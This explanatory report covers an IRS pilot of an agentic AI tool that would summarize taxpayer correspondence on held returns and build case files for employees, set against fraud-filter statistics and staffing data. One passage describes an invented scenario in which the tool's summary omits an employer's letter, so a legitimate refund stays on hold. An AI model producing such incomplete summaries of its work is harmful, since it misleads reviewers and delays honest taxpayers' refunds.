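# The IRS pilot of an agentic AI tool for potential tax fraud cases

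## What the IRS said about the pilot

In November 2026, an official at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US federal tax agency, said the agency is piloting an agentic AI tool for potential fraud cases. A potential fraud case is a tax return, along with the correspondence about it, that the IRS holds for review because something in it suggested identity theft or fraud. Fraud has not been proven at that stage, and some of these returns turn out to be valid. The tool would read what taxpayers send in after the IRS has put their returns on hold, summarize it, and assemble a file that an employee then uses to decide the case.

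The official was Jim Clifford, the agency's director of return integrity and compliance services. On 13 November 2026, he spoke on a panel at the Service Delivery and Experience Summit of ACT-IAC, an association of technology people from government and industry, and then gave an interview on the sidelines. The trade outlet FedScoop covered both the same day in Bracken's *IRS eyes agentic AI tool to help staffers process potential fraud cases* (2026). Nearly everything public about the tool comes from that one story, so its exact wording matters more than usual, including which words are Clifford's and which are the reporter's.

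### The office, and why refunds attract fraud

The IRS handles over 150 million returns in a filing season and pays out hundreds of billions of dollars in refunds, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. According to the IRS's *Taxpayer Services at-a-glance*, most of the taxpayers Clifford's division serves pay through withholding, in which an employer sends part of each paycheck to the government, and most get a refund. Taxpayers report their income, the tax already paid and any credits on the return, and these determine the refund. The IRS tells people to allow 21 days for the refund to arrive.

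That is quick for a payment based, at first, largely on the filer's own account. It also lets a thief commit identity-theft refund fraud by filing an invented return under someone else's name and Social Security number and collecting the refund before the real taxpayer files. *The IRS Continues to Improve the Detection and Prevention of Individual Identity Theft* (2026), by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS, reports that the agency stopped $7 billion in fraudulent refunds from the start of 2024 up to November 2025.

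Thieves have adapted to the filters. In a June release, the IRS (2026) warned that they increasingly steal the tax and financial records of taxpayers, businesses and tax preparers so that the returns they file look authentic. The more authentic a fake return looks, the harder it is to detect from the return alone, and the more the IRS has to rely on what the filer can show afterwards. Clifford wants to use the new tool in that later exchange with the filer.

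According to TIGTA (2025), Clifford's office, Return Integrity and Compliance Services, generally tries to catch fraudulent refunds before the IRS pays them. It is part of the Taxpayer Services Division, which is separate from the agency's criminal investigation arm. Some staff evaluate suspicious refunds, and others examine claims for refundable credits, such as the Earned Income Tax Credit, which the government pays even to people who owe no tax. Clifford also oversees the Security Summit, a partnership of the IRS, state tax agencies, software companies and tax professionals to fight identity theft.

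### Where the tool comes in

The IRS already runs incoming tax returns through machine-learning models, which are software that has learned from past data to score or sort new items. According to Clifford, the models first pick out returns with anomalies. Those returns then go into "buckets, for lack of a better technical word", where the IRS compares them with a lot of other data to see whether the risk of identity theft or fraud is high. The new tool is used after these steps.

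The buckets probably correspond to statuses that IRS employees already assign to returns. The IRS's *Revenue Protection Screening Procedures for Individual Master File Returns* (2026), a chapter of the agency's manual that took effect eleven days before Clifford spoke, describes filters and models that select returns. Employees then screen each return and give it a status. One status sends returns with signs of identity theft to the program that makes filers prove who they are. Another is for returns with unsubstantiated income and withholding, and another is for returns that check out. Clifford did not cite the manual, so the match is an inference. If it is right, people already do a good part of the sorting, which is easy to miss in the news story.

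Clifford called this stage "detecting fraud at the front door" and thinks the IRS is pretty good at it, citing a 99% accuracy figure. He sees room for agentic AI at the "back end", on the "rote steps of an audit or a fraud detection or a fraud remediation case". The word "audit" is surprising because the rest of his account concerns returns on hold. He may have meant only the examinations his office runs before it pays refunds, which focus on refundable credits. If he meant audits in general, the tool's reach would be much wider. "Fraud detection" is also awkward, because Bracken treats the difference between detecting fraud and helping to resolve fraud cases as the key to the whole announcement, and Clifford's list includes both.

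### The tasks, and the promise about judgment

In the interview, Clifford said the "clerical, rote work" includes organizing correspondence with a taxpayer and reading the pages the taxpayer sends in, the only two tasks mentioned in the story. He said the tool would "review the response, summarize it, build a case, and hand it off" to an employee when a decision is needed.

A large language model is a model trained on text that can read, summarize and write documents. An agent, or agentic AI tool, is software in which a language model carries out several steps toward a goal, choosing some of them itself and using other systems along the way. Bracken's story does not mention a language model, but it seems safe to infer that the tool uses one, because such models can read and summarize letters and it is hard to see what else would do this in a tool called "agentic". The tool would produce a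 case file, which contains a summary and the supporting material. The hand-off is the point at which the tool stops and an employee takes the case to decide it. From Clifford's wording, the tool seems to determine when a file has reached that point, although he did not say so explicitly.

He began that description with "What we want", so he was stating an aim. The story gives no results, such as an error rate, hours saved or a count of finished files.

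Clifford said the technology addresses the "constraints" on how fast employees can work, while "making judgments" will always remain with a human. The word "always" comes from Bracken's paraphrase, which presumably reflects what Clifford said but is not a quotation. Axios' *IRS deploys AI agents* (2025) reports on the IRS's adoption, a year earlier, of AI agents from the software company Salesforce. A Salesforce executive told the news site that the builders had put in guardrails so that the agents may not make final decisions or pay out money. That describes a limit in the software. Clifford's remark could describe the same sort of limit, an office rule that employees must follow, or the plan as it stands today.

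There is no timeline for deployment. Clifford said that the pilot is under development "on another workstream" and that the IRS will eventually extend the tool to other areas "once it's tested and proven to be successful". He did not say what the test involves or what result would count as success. Six weeks before Clifford's remarks, *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce* (Heckman, 2026) covered the chief's push for more AI at the agency, which had cut more than a quarter of its staff. Clifford also said that fraudsters make about a billion attempts a month to get at information they have no right to, and that he would like the law to let agencies share more data.

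### "Eyes" or "is piloting"

The article is inconsistent about how far along the tool is. The IRS is "eyeing" an agentic tool in the headline and piloting one in the first sentence. Further down, the agency is exploring how to use agentic AI, and the pilot is still in development. Near the end, the tool is described as a "likely" assist that the IRS "has coming".

The headline's "eyes" could mean that the IRS is only considering a tool, while "piloting" ordinarily means that a working version exists. "Piloting" deserves more weight, because headlines compress and the first sentence attributes its version to Clifford. Probably someone is building and trying out a version of the tool, and employees do not yet use it in their regular work. That reading fits all the phrases, but it is a reconstruction, and it doesn't settle whether the software is already reading anybody's mail, which a taxpayer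 would most want to know.

### What is not public

The IRS does not appear to have published anything of its own about the pilot. These points remain open:

- which company supplies the tool, if an outside company does
- which language model it runs on
- how many cases the pilot covers
- whether those cases belong to real taxpayers who are waiting for an answer
- whether the employee who receives the case file also sees the original pages
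- what the IRS stores: the summary, the material behind it, the version of the software

The best lead on the supplier concerns Enterprise File Storage, a platform the IRS uses to turn paper and faxed correspondence into digital work. OrangeSlices AI's *IRS RFI Seeks Industry Input on Expanding Enterprise File Storage Platform*, a trade summary of an IRS request for information, lists automated document processing and automated case summaries among the planned additions, both built with products from the software company Pega. The expanded platform should handle more than 60 million pages. The planned additions sound a lot like what Clifford described, and the platform has links to Clifford's office. The IRS's *Return Integrity & Verification Operation Managers Guide* (2026) lists it among the tools that managers there must know, and an earlier notice on OrangeSlices AI requested a digital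 workflow on it for the Taxpayer Protection Program, which holds returns suspected of identity theft until the filer proves who they are. However, the request for information is market research rather than a purchase, and the summary doesn't mention a pilot or connect the request with Clifford's remarks.

The other leads are weaker. The Salesforce agents do summarize cases and run searches, but Axios places them in the Office of Chief Counsel, the Taxpayer Advocate Service and the Office of Appeals, not Clifford's office. The data company Palantir won an order worth up to about $2.25 million in March 2026 for a platform that the same managers' guide lists. HigherGov, a database of federal contracts, gives its purpose as fraud detection and compliance analytics, which is front-end rather than back-end work. As for the model, the Treasury Department, the parent of the IRS, asked in February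 2026 how it might buy access to the most advanced AI models directly from the companies that make them, according to SamSearch's *Request For Information (RFI)* (2026), but that access could serve any number of projects.

Federal agencies must also keep an inventory of their AI uses and, with exceptions, publish it. FedScoop's *IRS ramps up AI use amid staff cuts, Treasury inventory shows* counted 61 IRS entries. Two were agentic, but neither was Clifford's tool and neither had been deployed. One checks the code that sets up the agency's cloud systems. The other decides where to send scanned mail from taxpayers, which is related work, but it doesn't build cases.

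The pilot's absence from the public inventory proves little, though. The inventory came out months before Clifford spoke, and agencies may leave some uses out of the published version. Cohn (2026) reported in *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* that the IRS had hundreds of AI uses by late September and had not yet assessed the risks of some of them. The public list has only 61, so a pilot for fraud cases could easily be in an unpublished part or not be on the list yet.

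It is harder to guess whether the pilot uses real cases, because a pilot does not need them. The IRS could run the tool on cases it closed long ago and compare the summaries with what its employees concluded. It could also use invented cases, since the Treasury inventory lists a working IRS system that generates artificial data and simulates fraud cases. It could equally well try the tool on newly arrived mail. The difference matters to taxpayers because a bad summary of a live case could delay someone's refund.

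Kerry Thornhill takes up the question about original pages in Contestability's *The IRS says an AI agent will "build a case"* (2026), a research note of 28 November that is apparently the only later piece of writing on the pilot. Thornhill imagines a woman whose return the IRS holds for an identity check. She answers that she has changed address and sends her lease, a utility bill and a letter from her employer as proof. The tool summarizes these as "address documents provided", and the employee, who has a queue to get through, reads that and keeps the hold in place. If the summary left out the employer's letter, the woman has no way to find out. Thornhill makes clear that the example is invented, and the note adds no new facts about the pilot. An employee could catch the omission in a minute with the scanned letter open next to the summary, but not from the summary alone. If the IRS kept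 neither the summary nor a record of which pages the tool had read, nobody could reconstruct the mistake later.

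## How a return becomes a potential fraud case

A potential fraud case may not involve fraud, since about half of the returns that the IRS's identity-theft filters flag turn out to be legitimate. The woman in Thornhill's invented example had filed a legitimate return and had only moved house.

### Errors, audits, confirmed thefts and crimes

The IRS stops returns for all sorts of reasons, and most of them have nothing to do with fraud. The National Taxpayer Advocate's *Objectives Report to Congress* (2026) gives a breakdown for the 2026 filing season, when the IRS suspended about 14.2 million individual returns during processing. (The Advocate is the official inside the IRS who represents taxpayers' interests.)

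| Why the IRS suspended the return | Returns |
|---|---|
| Unpostable: errors or mismatched data keep it from posting to the taxpayer's account | 4,662,000 |
| Error resolution: the taxpayer made a math error, or an employee mistyped a paper return | 4,243,000 |
| Suspected identity theft: an identity-theft filter flagged it | 2,600,000 |
| Reject: information is missing or incorrect | 1,771,000 |
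| Suspected fraud: a filter for other refund fraud flagged it | 896,000 |

The potential fraud cases are the returns suspended for suspected identity theft or suspected fraud. There were about 3.5 million of them, a quarter of the suspended returns and 2.5% of all the individual returns the IRS received that season.

Honest errors probably account for most of the rest. The Advocate's example is a newly married woman who signs with her spouse's last name, so that her name no longer matches her Social Security number. Fraud differs from error in intent, which a tax return doesn't show. If a father claims a credit for a child who lived mostly with her mother, he has made an error if he misread the rules and committed fraud if he knew better, but the return is identical either way. An honest taxpayer can also have a fraudulent return. GAO's *Tax Fraud Costs Up to $304 Billion Each Year* explains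 that some tax preparers file false returns without their clients' knowledge. A filter reacts to the numbers on the return, so someone still has to find out whether anyone intended fraud, and who.

An audit reviews a return for overall compliance with tax law and can begin without any suspicion of fraud. Suspicion may arise during the audit, because the IRS trains its auditors to recognize signs of fraud. A refund hold begins with that suspicion and has a narrower purpose, which is to check whether the filer is who they claim to be or whether the income and withholding on the return are real.

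A potential fraud case can end in confirmed identity theft, either because the real taxpayer tells the IRS that someone else filed the return or because the filer fails to prove their identity. The IRS then takes the return out of processing and puts an identity-theft marker on the taxpayer's account. Most cases don't end this way; according to TIGTA, the identity-theft filters selected 4.4 million returns in 2024, and by late December the IRS had confirmed 185,000 of them as identity theft.

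Criminal investigations are rarer still. GAO counts just over 2,600 that the IRS opened in fiscal year 2024, along with 1,400 fraud penalties worth $115 million. That is roughly one investigation for every 1,700 returns that the identity-theft filters selected, and many of those investigations must have been unrelated to the filters. The distinction matters because Clifford's phrase "build a case" can sound like preparation for a prosecution. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) does mention several AI-enabled tools that the IRS contracted for to help build criminal cases, and that were missing from its inventory of AI uses, but no public source connects them with Clifford's pilot.

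### Three routes to a flag

Clifford described a sequence in which models find anomalies and the returns then go into buckets. But the *IRM Procedural Update* (2026), a January amendment to the IRS's manual, gives three parallel ways for a return to enter the Taxpayer Protection Program.

One way a return reaches the program is through the Dependent Database, where a set of models scores returns on how strongly they resemble identity theft. Returns that score above a cut-off go to the program. The IRS doesn't publish the models or the cut-off because thieves could use them to avoid detection.

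Another is the Return Review Program, a system that screens returns with filters. A filter is a set of criteria that a return either meets or doesn't. TIGTA's *Interim Results of the 2026 Filing Season* (2026) lists some of the characteristics that the identity-theft filters use:

- the income and withholding on the return
- whether the person had to file at all
- the taxpayer's age
- the taxpayer's filing history
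- whether the taxpayer is in prison

Some filters also skip returns below a minimum dollar amount. Suppose a return is filed in the name of a 79-year-old who hasn't filed for six years. It reports a large salary with heavy withholding and asks for a $9,000 refund. Each of those facts could have an innocent explanation, but together they are what a thief with a stolen Social Security number might submit.

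The remaining route is manual selection by employees of Return Integrity Verification Operations, which is part of Clifford's office. Some leads come from outside the agency. For instance, a bank may send back a suspicious refund, and the IRS then flags the return after the refund has been paid. States, financial companies and the tax industry also send the IRS alerts about new schemes. By August of fiscal year 2025, the agency had received 312 of these alerts that year and acted on 94, for example by writing a new filter or looking into particular accounts.

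The IRS also has a tool that combines the results of several machine-learning models to flag possible fraud, which a person then reviews. The Treasury inventory lists it as a confidence threshold tool, FedScoop reported. The published description doesn't explain how the tool weighs the models, or whether it feeds the Taxpayer Protection Program or some other part of the agency. A tool that flagged a return only when all the models agreed would bother fewer honest filers, but miss more thieves, than one that needed only a single suspicious result.

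Any filter can only compare a return with information the IRS already has, and early in the year many statements from employers and other payers have not arrived. Employers must send in wage statements by January 31, but payers of pensions and gambling winnings have until March 31. In the 2024 season, according to TIGTA, the IRS had no matching statement for 15 million of the 20 million returns that reported pension or retirement income when it received them. Those returns claimed over $46 billion in refunds. In 2026, the IRS began holding some suspicious returns longer so that more statements could arrive before it decided how to handle the returns.

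A flag puts a marker on the taxpayer's account, which usually keeps the return from posting and the refund from going out. The IRS then checks its own records and, if they confirm the filer's identity, releases the return without contacting anyone. It cleared 955,000 selections this way in 2024 and 2025 (up to November). A weekly analysis also removes returns that seem unlikely to involve identity theft, without establishing who filed them. The IRS writes to the remaining filers and asks them to prove their identity. Clifford's tool would read the replies, so it would have no role in cases the IRS clears from its own records. The number of flags therefore overstates the number of cases the tool could work on.

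According to the manual, the IRS scores some returns a second time, for fraud other than identity theft, after it confirms the filer's identity. If the second score is bad, employees must verify the income and withholding before they release the refund. Under the manual's instructions, employees should apologize to callers who got a letter although their returns didn't meet the program's criteria, and tell them to disregard it.

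The number of filters is unclear. TIGTA's May audit lists 76 identity-theft filters for the 2025 season, while its June audit lists 295 for the same season and 294 for 2026. Neither audit mentions the other's figure. Perhaps one counts families of filters and the other counts every variant, but that's a guess.

### How many flags, and how many are wrong

The identity-theft filters flagged more than 2.1 million returns in the 2025 filing season, according to the National Taxpayer Advocate (2025). The 2.6 million flagged in 2026 is about a quarter more. The increase may not reflect more attempted theft, since IRS managers told TIGTA that selections were low in 2025 and returned to normal in 2026. The increase was sharpest early in the season, with 1.3 million returns selected by late February, compared with 678,000 a year earlier.

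Calendar-year figures are higher because returns keep coming in after April. There were 4.4 million selections in 2024 and 3.0 million in 2025 up to late November. Comparisons between years need the same kind of count for each year.

TIGTA reports that 52% of the returns selected in 2024 were legitimate, down from 55% in 2023 and an average of 59% from 2018 through 2022. According to the audit, 2.4 million legitimate returns were selected in 2024, or 1.4% of the 163.5 million returns filed that year.

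People call both of these percentages a false-positive rate, but they don't contradict each other because they measure the same returns against different totals. The 52% is a share of flagged returns, so it is the chance that a flagged taxpayer is honest. The 1.4% is a share of everyone who files, which makes it roughly the chance that an honest taxpayer will be flagged. The IRS can therefore truthfully tell the public that its filters leave almost everybody alone, even though the Advocate is right to complain that most of the flags are wrong.

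Another problem with the 52% figure is that the other 48% isn't all fraud. Subtracting the 2.4 million legitimate returns and 185,000 confirmed thefts from the 4.4 million selections in 2024 leaves about 1.8 million. The IRS keeps evaluating selected returns until it reaches a determination, so some of these were probably still pending. Many must belong to filers who never answered the letter. Silence is evidence of fraud because a thief has good reason not to answer, but it isn't proof, because a legitimate filer who has moved might never receive the letter, as could have happened to the woman in Thornhill's example. Depending on how those 1.8 million returns came out, anywhere from 4% to 45% of the year's flags were fraud. The true share is probably much nearer the top of that range, but the published figures aren't enough to determine it.

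For 2024, the IRS widened some of its identity-theft filters, which caught more suspect returns but also stopped more legitimate ones. The filters had excluded one group of returns (TIGTA redacted which one), and the IRS added it after noticing more fraud there. Selections in the group rose from 78,000 to 263,000, and the legitimate share rose from 22% to 50%. Returns that the IRS had not found legitimate therefore rose from about 61,000 to 132,000, while legitimate ones rose from about 17,000 to 132,000. The change stopped about eight more legitimate returns for every five more suspect ones.

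Stopping some legitimate returns for an identity check may still be worthwhile. IRS managers argue that the check burdens taxpayers much less than having a thief's return post to their account, since victims then wait about 18 months for the agency to resolve the problem. A low false-positive rate therefore can't be the only goal, because the IRS could eliminate false positives by switching off its filters.

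### What "99% accurate" could mean

According to Bracken, the 99% Clifford cited refers to stopping identity thieves who try to collect refunds. Clifford said the figure is based on "all estimates and studies", but the story doesn't name the studies or explain what the 99% is a percentage of.

The natural reading, that the IRS stops 99% of all the identity-theft refund fraud that thieves attempt, is hard to believe, at least for 2026. Clifford may have meant this, since the agency would have to estimate the fraud it missed and he did mention estimates. But the IRS protected $4.2 billion from identity thieves in 2024, and if that was 99% of what they tried to take, they got away with only about $42 million. In 2025 TIGTA estimated that staff losses among the people who stop fraudulent refunds might by themselves let through nearly $360 million in the next filing season. For that to be 1% of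 the total, thieves would have to try for $36 billion. The comparison is rough, because TIGTA's figure was a forecast and may include other kinds of refund fraud. Some fraud also goes unnoticed, and the authentic-looking returns that the IRS warned about in June are the ones most likely to be missing from any estimate.

A published figure fits the number better. TIGTA reported that in the 2025 season the IRS stopped the refunds on 99% of the fraudulent returns it identified, worth more than $2 billion. Early in the 2026 season, TIGTA counted 32,515 stopped out of 32,875 identified, or 98.9%. The IRS sometimes recognizes a scheme only after it has paid, and those returns lower the rate. But the rate leaves out fraudulent returns that the agency never recognizes, so the IRS could miss half of all fraud and still score 99%. The figure also doesn't match Clifford's words exactly, because these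 returns come from known fraud schemes and TIGTA reports identity theft separately.

"Accuracy" also has a technical meaning, which is the share of all returns that the system correctly sorts as fraudulent or honest. This would be a poor measure, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 140 million people file and 1 million of the returns are fraudulent. The filters catch 90% of the fraudulent returns but also flag 1% of the honest ones.

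| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 900,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Honest | 1,390,000 | 137,610,000 | 139,000,000 |
| Total | 2,290,000 | 137,710,000 | 140,000,000 |

The system classifies 138.5 million of 140 million returns correctly, so it is 98.9% accurate. But only 39% of the returns it flags are fraudulent (900,000 of 2.29 million), and it misses another 100,000 fraudulent returns. A system that flagged nothing would stop no fraud but would be more accurate, at 99.3%, because it would be right about all 139 million honest returns.

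Fraud is so rare that even though the filters flag only 1% of honest returns and 90% of fraudulent ones, most flags fall on honest returns. Statisticians call the mistake of overlooking this "base-rate neglect." The rarer fraud is, the smaller the share of flags that are correct. If there were 200,000 fraudulent returns instead of 1 million, only 11% of the flags from the same filters would be fraud. These invented figures are fairly close to the real ones. The example produces 2.29 million flags, compared with 2.6 million in 2026, and 61% of them fall on honest returns, compared with a published average of 59% for 2018 through 2022.

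Finally, the 99% could be the share of honest returns that the filters leave alone. TIGTA's figures for 2024 give a share of about 98.5%, which a speaker on a conference panel might have rounded to 99%. A share that high would be good for honest filers, but it doesn't measure how many thieves the IRS stops.

Of these, the share of identified fraud stopped before payment seems the most likely source, because it is the one that TIGTA published as 99%. No reading that the public figures support would mean that a flagged return is 99% likely to be fraudulent. Every case the pilot tool prepares would already carry a flag, so an employee who opened one with "99% accurate" in mind would expect it to be fraud. In the invented example, that employee would be wrong three times out of five.

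### What the $116 billion to $304 billion covers

To show what is at stake, Bracken cites the $116 billion to $304 billion that the federal government loses to tax fraud each year. The range comes from GAO's *Tax Fraud*, published in September, and Bracken's description is fair, since GAO describes it the same way in the title. But the range covers far more than a tool like Clifford's could help to save, and readers could easily confuse the two in a story about refunds on hold.

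GAO based the estimate on data for 2018 through 2024 and included both detected and undetected fraud. The estimate covers identity-theft refunds, false returns by tax preparers, deliberate underpayment by people and businesses, and the shadow economy, meaning legal work that people hide from the government. It therefore includes fraud that refund filters can't flag, such as that of a plumber who takes cash and never files a return. The total is roughly 2% to 6% of the federal tax that people and businesses owed for 2022.

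GAO's summary doesn't give a separate figure for identity theft, but the IRS reports that it kept $7 billion from identity thieves over 2024 and most of 2025. That is about $3.5 billion a year, or 3% of the low end of GAO's range. The IRS also credits the Return Review Program with preventing $88 billion in refunds from 2018 through 2024, but that total consists of "invalid, and potentially fraudulent" refunds, so it may well include honest mistakes.

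The 99% and the $116 billion in Bracken's story can't refer to the same problem. If the IRS stops 99% of identity-theft refund fraud, the fraud it misses comes to tens of millions of dollars a year, less than a thousandth of GAO's lowest figure. The 99% must measure something else if losses from identity theft are anywhere near GAO's range.

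## What happens after a return is flagged, and whether clerical work is the bottleneck

Clifford argues that clerical work slows employees down and that they could get through more cases if the tool did it for them. That is plausible for replies that arrive on paper. But many filers whose returns are on hold never send the IRS any documents, and in 2026 one of the weakest points in the process was a phone line, which a tool for reading mail would not fix.

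### One held return, from the letter to the refund

The IRS sends one letter to the woman in Thornhill's example, whose return is in the Taxpayer Protection Program. According to the National Taxpayer Advocate, the three ways to answer are calling the program's toll-free line, using an online application, or visiting a Taxpayer Assistance Center, a local IRS office. The letter tells her which she must use. The IRS doesn't contact her again if she fails to answer, so if the letter doesn't reach her, she may learn of the hold only by asking where her refund is.

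A July 2025 amendment to the IRS manual lists several versions of the letter. One offers the online option. Another goes to filers who must visit a center in person, generally even if they mail documents. Visiting a center has become harder because the number of fully staffed centers fell from 102 in the 2025 filing season to 42 in 2026.

Mail isn't one of the Advocate's three options, but people do reply by mail and fax, and the manual assigns those replies to "paper groups" within the program. Clifford spoke of reading the pages that taxpayers send in, so this is probably where his tool would fit. An employee in a paper group checks out a batch of replies and researches each account before contacting anyone. A blank reply counts as no reply, and the employee destroys it. If the filer writes that someone else filed the return, the employee follows the procedure for identity theft. If she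 says the return is hers, the employee looks for these papers:

- the letter from the IRS
- a copy of the return she filed
- a copy of the previous year's return, if she filed one
- supporting documents, such as wage statements
- proof of her identity

The lease, utility bill and employer's letter in Thornhill's example might help to show who the woman is, but she did not include her return. Under these rules, an employee who read every page would probably still find the reply incomplete and keep the hold. Thornhill's worry still applies, since a summary could just as easily omit a copy of the return that the woman had sent.

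If she sends everything, the employee checks whether the documents look valid, using IRS records and outside sources such as Accurint, a commercial database. If they do, the employee accepts her identity and then checks whether the return the IRS received is the one she filed, because a thief who has broken into an account can change a return. The employee compares the address, refund amount and bank details on the two copies. Under the manual, the refund amount must come from the tax form itself, because a preparer's summary page may show a smaller sum after fees. If only the bank details differ, the IRS mails a check to the address on the return. If nothing matches, the employee treats the return as identity theft.

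If everything checks out, the employee records the result, destroys the letter and the copy of the return as classified waste, and releases the return, which may still go through the second round of fraud scoring. If the papers are insufficient, the filer can try again. If she sends the same papers and the employee still can't decide, the IRS writes to tell her it could not authenticate her, and the employee destroys the papers. After that, nobody in the pilot could trace a bad summary back to the papers unless the IRS had kept a scan.

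When a return is flagged for fraud other than identity theft, employees in Clifford's office check the income and withholding against wage statements and similar records. The return stays on hold until the IRS or the taxpayer can confirm the numbers. The Advocate reports about 218,000 of these flags up to mid-April 2026. By then the IRS had verified 28% of the returns, compared with 42% a year earlier. The 218,000 flags can't be the same count as the 896,000 suspensions for suspected fraud, which cover nearly the same months.

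### Victims' claims and audits by mail

The often-reported wait of nearly two years applies to victims of tax identity theft, whose cases go to a separate unit, Identity Theft Victim Assistance. The unit has to correct the account before the real taxpayer gets a refund.

These cases took about 19 months on average in 2023. The Daily Herald reported that the average rose by 120 days in fiscal year 2024, to almost two years. By the end of the 2025 filing season it had fallen to about 20 months, with 387,000 cases pending, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service (2025). In fiscal year 2026 the average was still about 20 months (600 days), but the backlog had grown by roughly 30%, to more than 500,000 cases. Current Federal Tax Developments' *Taxpayer Advocate Releases Fiscal Year 2026 Objectives Report to Congress* reports that the Advocate's objective was 120 days by the end of 2025 and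 90 days by the end of 2026. Most of the people waiting can't easily afford the delay, since 69% of them in fiscal year 2023 had incomes at or below two and a half times the federal poverty level.

The average closing time rose in 2024 even though the IRS appears to have closed more cases, possibly because the average covers only closed cases and so rises when employees close the oldest ones. Average closing time could therefore be a misleading measure of Clifford's tool, since it could rise for a while even if the tool works well.

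Clifford's phrase "fraud remediation" could include repairing victims' accounts, but his description of a tool that would "review the response" better fits held returns, where the taxpayer has answered a question from the IRS.

An audit by mail also starts with a letter and a request for papers, but it checks what the return claims. The IRS might ask a father to show that his daughter lived with him for most of the year, and he could end up owing more tax. He might send school records, medical records and a note from a landlord. Identity checks call for a fairly standard set of papers, so time savings measured on them might not carry over to audits.

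### How long filers wait

The IRS flagged 2.6 million returns for identity theft in the 2026 season. By April 18, it had released 887,000 of them after taxpayers verified their identity and another 269,000 based on its own records. It had confirmed 59,000 as identity theft, leaving about 1.4 million without a reported outcome. The Advocate gives no average wait for the identity theft program alone. Across all kinds of suspended returns, about 1.1 million taxpayers got their refunds later than normal processing times allow, with an average wait of about five and a half weeks.

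The program's phone line received 2.4 million calls, and employees answered 19% of them, the lowest share among the ten busiest IRS lines. Callers who got through waited an average of 20 minutes. The agency's own measure, which excludes callers who never reach the queue, was 21%, down from 29% the year before. Across the agency, employees answered 21% of all calls, down from 25%, and the average hold time rose from 8 minutes to 14, according to Bramwell (2026), in *Taxpayer Advocate Tells Congress About IRS Hits and Misses This Tax Season*.

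Employees answered 459,000 calls on the program's line. Even if every call verified a different person, about 428,000 of the 887,000 taxpayers who verified their identity must have done it some other way. There is no published count of how many used the mail, so it is impossible to say whether the tool would have many mailed replies to read or few. Online accounts could add to the reading, since taxpayers can now upload documents through them in response to certain notices.

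### Whether staff time is what holds cases up

The efficiency argument has four premises: staff time limits how fast cases close, much of that time goes to clerical work, a tool can take over that work, and employees will spend the time saved on decisions. Bracken quotes Clifford on the "constraints" employees face and on making them "more efficient", which covers the first two premises fairly well. The last two are inferences about what he must have in mind.

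The staff cuts of 2025 are the best evidence that staff time matters. The IRS had about 102,000 employees before the 2025 filing season and about 74,000 at the start of the next one, a drop of 27%. Automated work held up well, with the agency processing 138.6 million individual returns in the 2026 season, slightly more than the year before. But employees answered 20% fewer calls, and the backlog of returns and letters that needed manual processing grew from 9 million to 10.5 million.

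This wasn't a clean experiment, because the IRS also had to implement more than 100 tax-law changes, went through several leaders, and deliberately moved staff time from some phone lines to correspondence. Still, the pattern suggests that staff time was limited.

In April, however, the agency's chief executive, Frank Bisignano, told senators that the IRS had "less people and better results", according to FedScoop's *IRS chief tells receptive Republicans, doubting Democrats* (2026). That is a fair description of what happened to returns that went straight through the computers, but not to people who needed an employee. Senator Warren's office (2026) quotes an internal memo in which IRS officials wrote that "ongoing staffing shortages" had put the season at risk, and accuses Bisignano of repeatedly denying to Congress that there was a shortage.

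The IRS has since been hiring. NOTUS reported that it got fast-track authority to do so through September, and *IRS Agrees to Lift Hiring Freeze for Taxpayer Services*, from Senator Warnock's office, reports that the agency lifted the freeze for Clifford's division. But *IRS missed hiring goals for 2026 tax season* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that the agency had fallen short of those goals and temporarily reassigned hundreds of employees to fill the gaps. By October the IRS had hired more than 4,000 people that year, but Heckman reported that headcount was mostly unchanged, so the new hires had apparently done little more than replace people who left.

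Experience may also matter more than headcount. Heckman (2026), in *IRS workforce issues prominent among watchdog’s FY27 priorities*, reports that TIGTA found the number of employees was in line with historical levels, but that the cuts had come fast and taken many experienced people. If the paper groups lack people who have seen a lot of forged wage statements, a good summary of the mail won't make up for that missing experience.

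Better scheduling could also free up staff time, without any change to how mail is read. Some IRS employees outside Clifford's office handle both phones and correspondence, and when the agency has aimed for its highest levels of phone service, they have spent up to 34% of their time waiting for a call. In the 2023 filing season, this came to nearly 1.3 million hours. The Advocate calculates that, at the 1.21 cases an hour they were closing, these employees could have finished more than 1.5 million additional cases in that time.

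The IRS can also avoid creating clerical work by using its own records to release flagged returns. It released 269,000 returns in the program this way in the 2026 season, up from 24,000 in the same part of 2025. Each release saved an employee the entire exchange with the filer, while the tool would save only part of that exchange.

### How much of the work is clerical

There is no published figure for the clerical share of the work, and Clifford didn't give one, but the tasks described in the manual give some indication. Logging a reply, writing up the result and closing the case are clearly clerical, and comparing two refund amounts is nearly so. Deciding whether a document is genuine is not. Reading the reply falls somewhere in between, and it may well take longer than all the logging and note-writing combined, so the clerical share depends heavily on how one classifies it. Employees must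 already use a program called the Taxpayer Verification Tool to resolve accounts whenever it is available. If that program has taken over some of the easy clerical steps, an AI tool has less clerical work left to reduce.

The time saved depends heavily on how much of the work is clerical. Suppose, with invented numbers, that clerical work takes 60% of the time an employee spends on a case and the tool cuts that part to a fifth. The clerical part shrinks from 60% to 12% of the original time and the other 40% is unchanged, so the case takes 52% as long as before. If only 30% is clerical, the case takes 70% plus 6%, or 76%, as long. In general, if *c* is the clerical share and *r* is the fraction of it that remains, the new handling time as a fraction of the old is (1 − *c*) + *c* × *r*.

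An employee would also have to check the tool's work. The last two columns of the table assume that checking takes 10% of the original handling time.

| Clerical share | New handling time | Extra cases per hour | New handling time with checking | Extra cases per hour with checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 52% | 92% | 62% | 61% |
| 30% | 76% | 32% | 86% | 16% |

In the 30% case, a modest amount of checking cancels half the gain. Even a tool that eliminated the clerical work and needed no checking would leave 70% of the work, so employees could close at most 43% more cases per hour. Speeding up one part of a job can't save more time than that part took, a limit computer engineers call Amdahl's law.

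### Whether a tool would really remove the work

Today's language models can read and summarize leases and wage statements, so it is plausible in principle that a tool can do the clerical work. Past automation at the IRS gives some reason for caution, because removing work from some employees can shift it to others.

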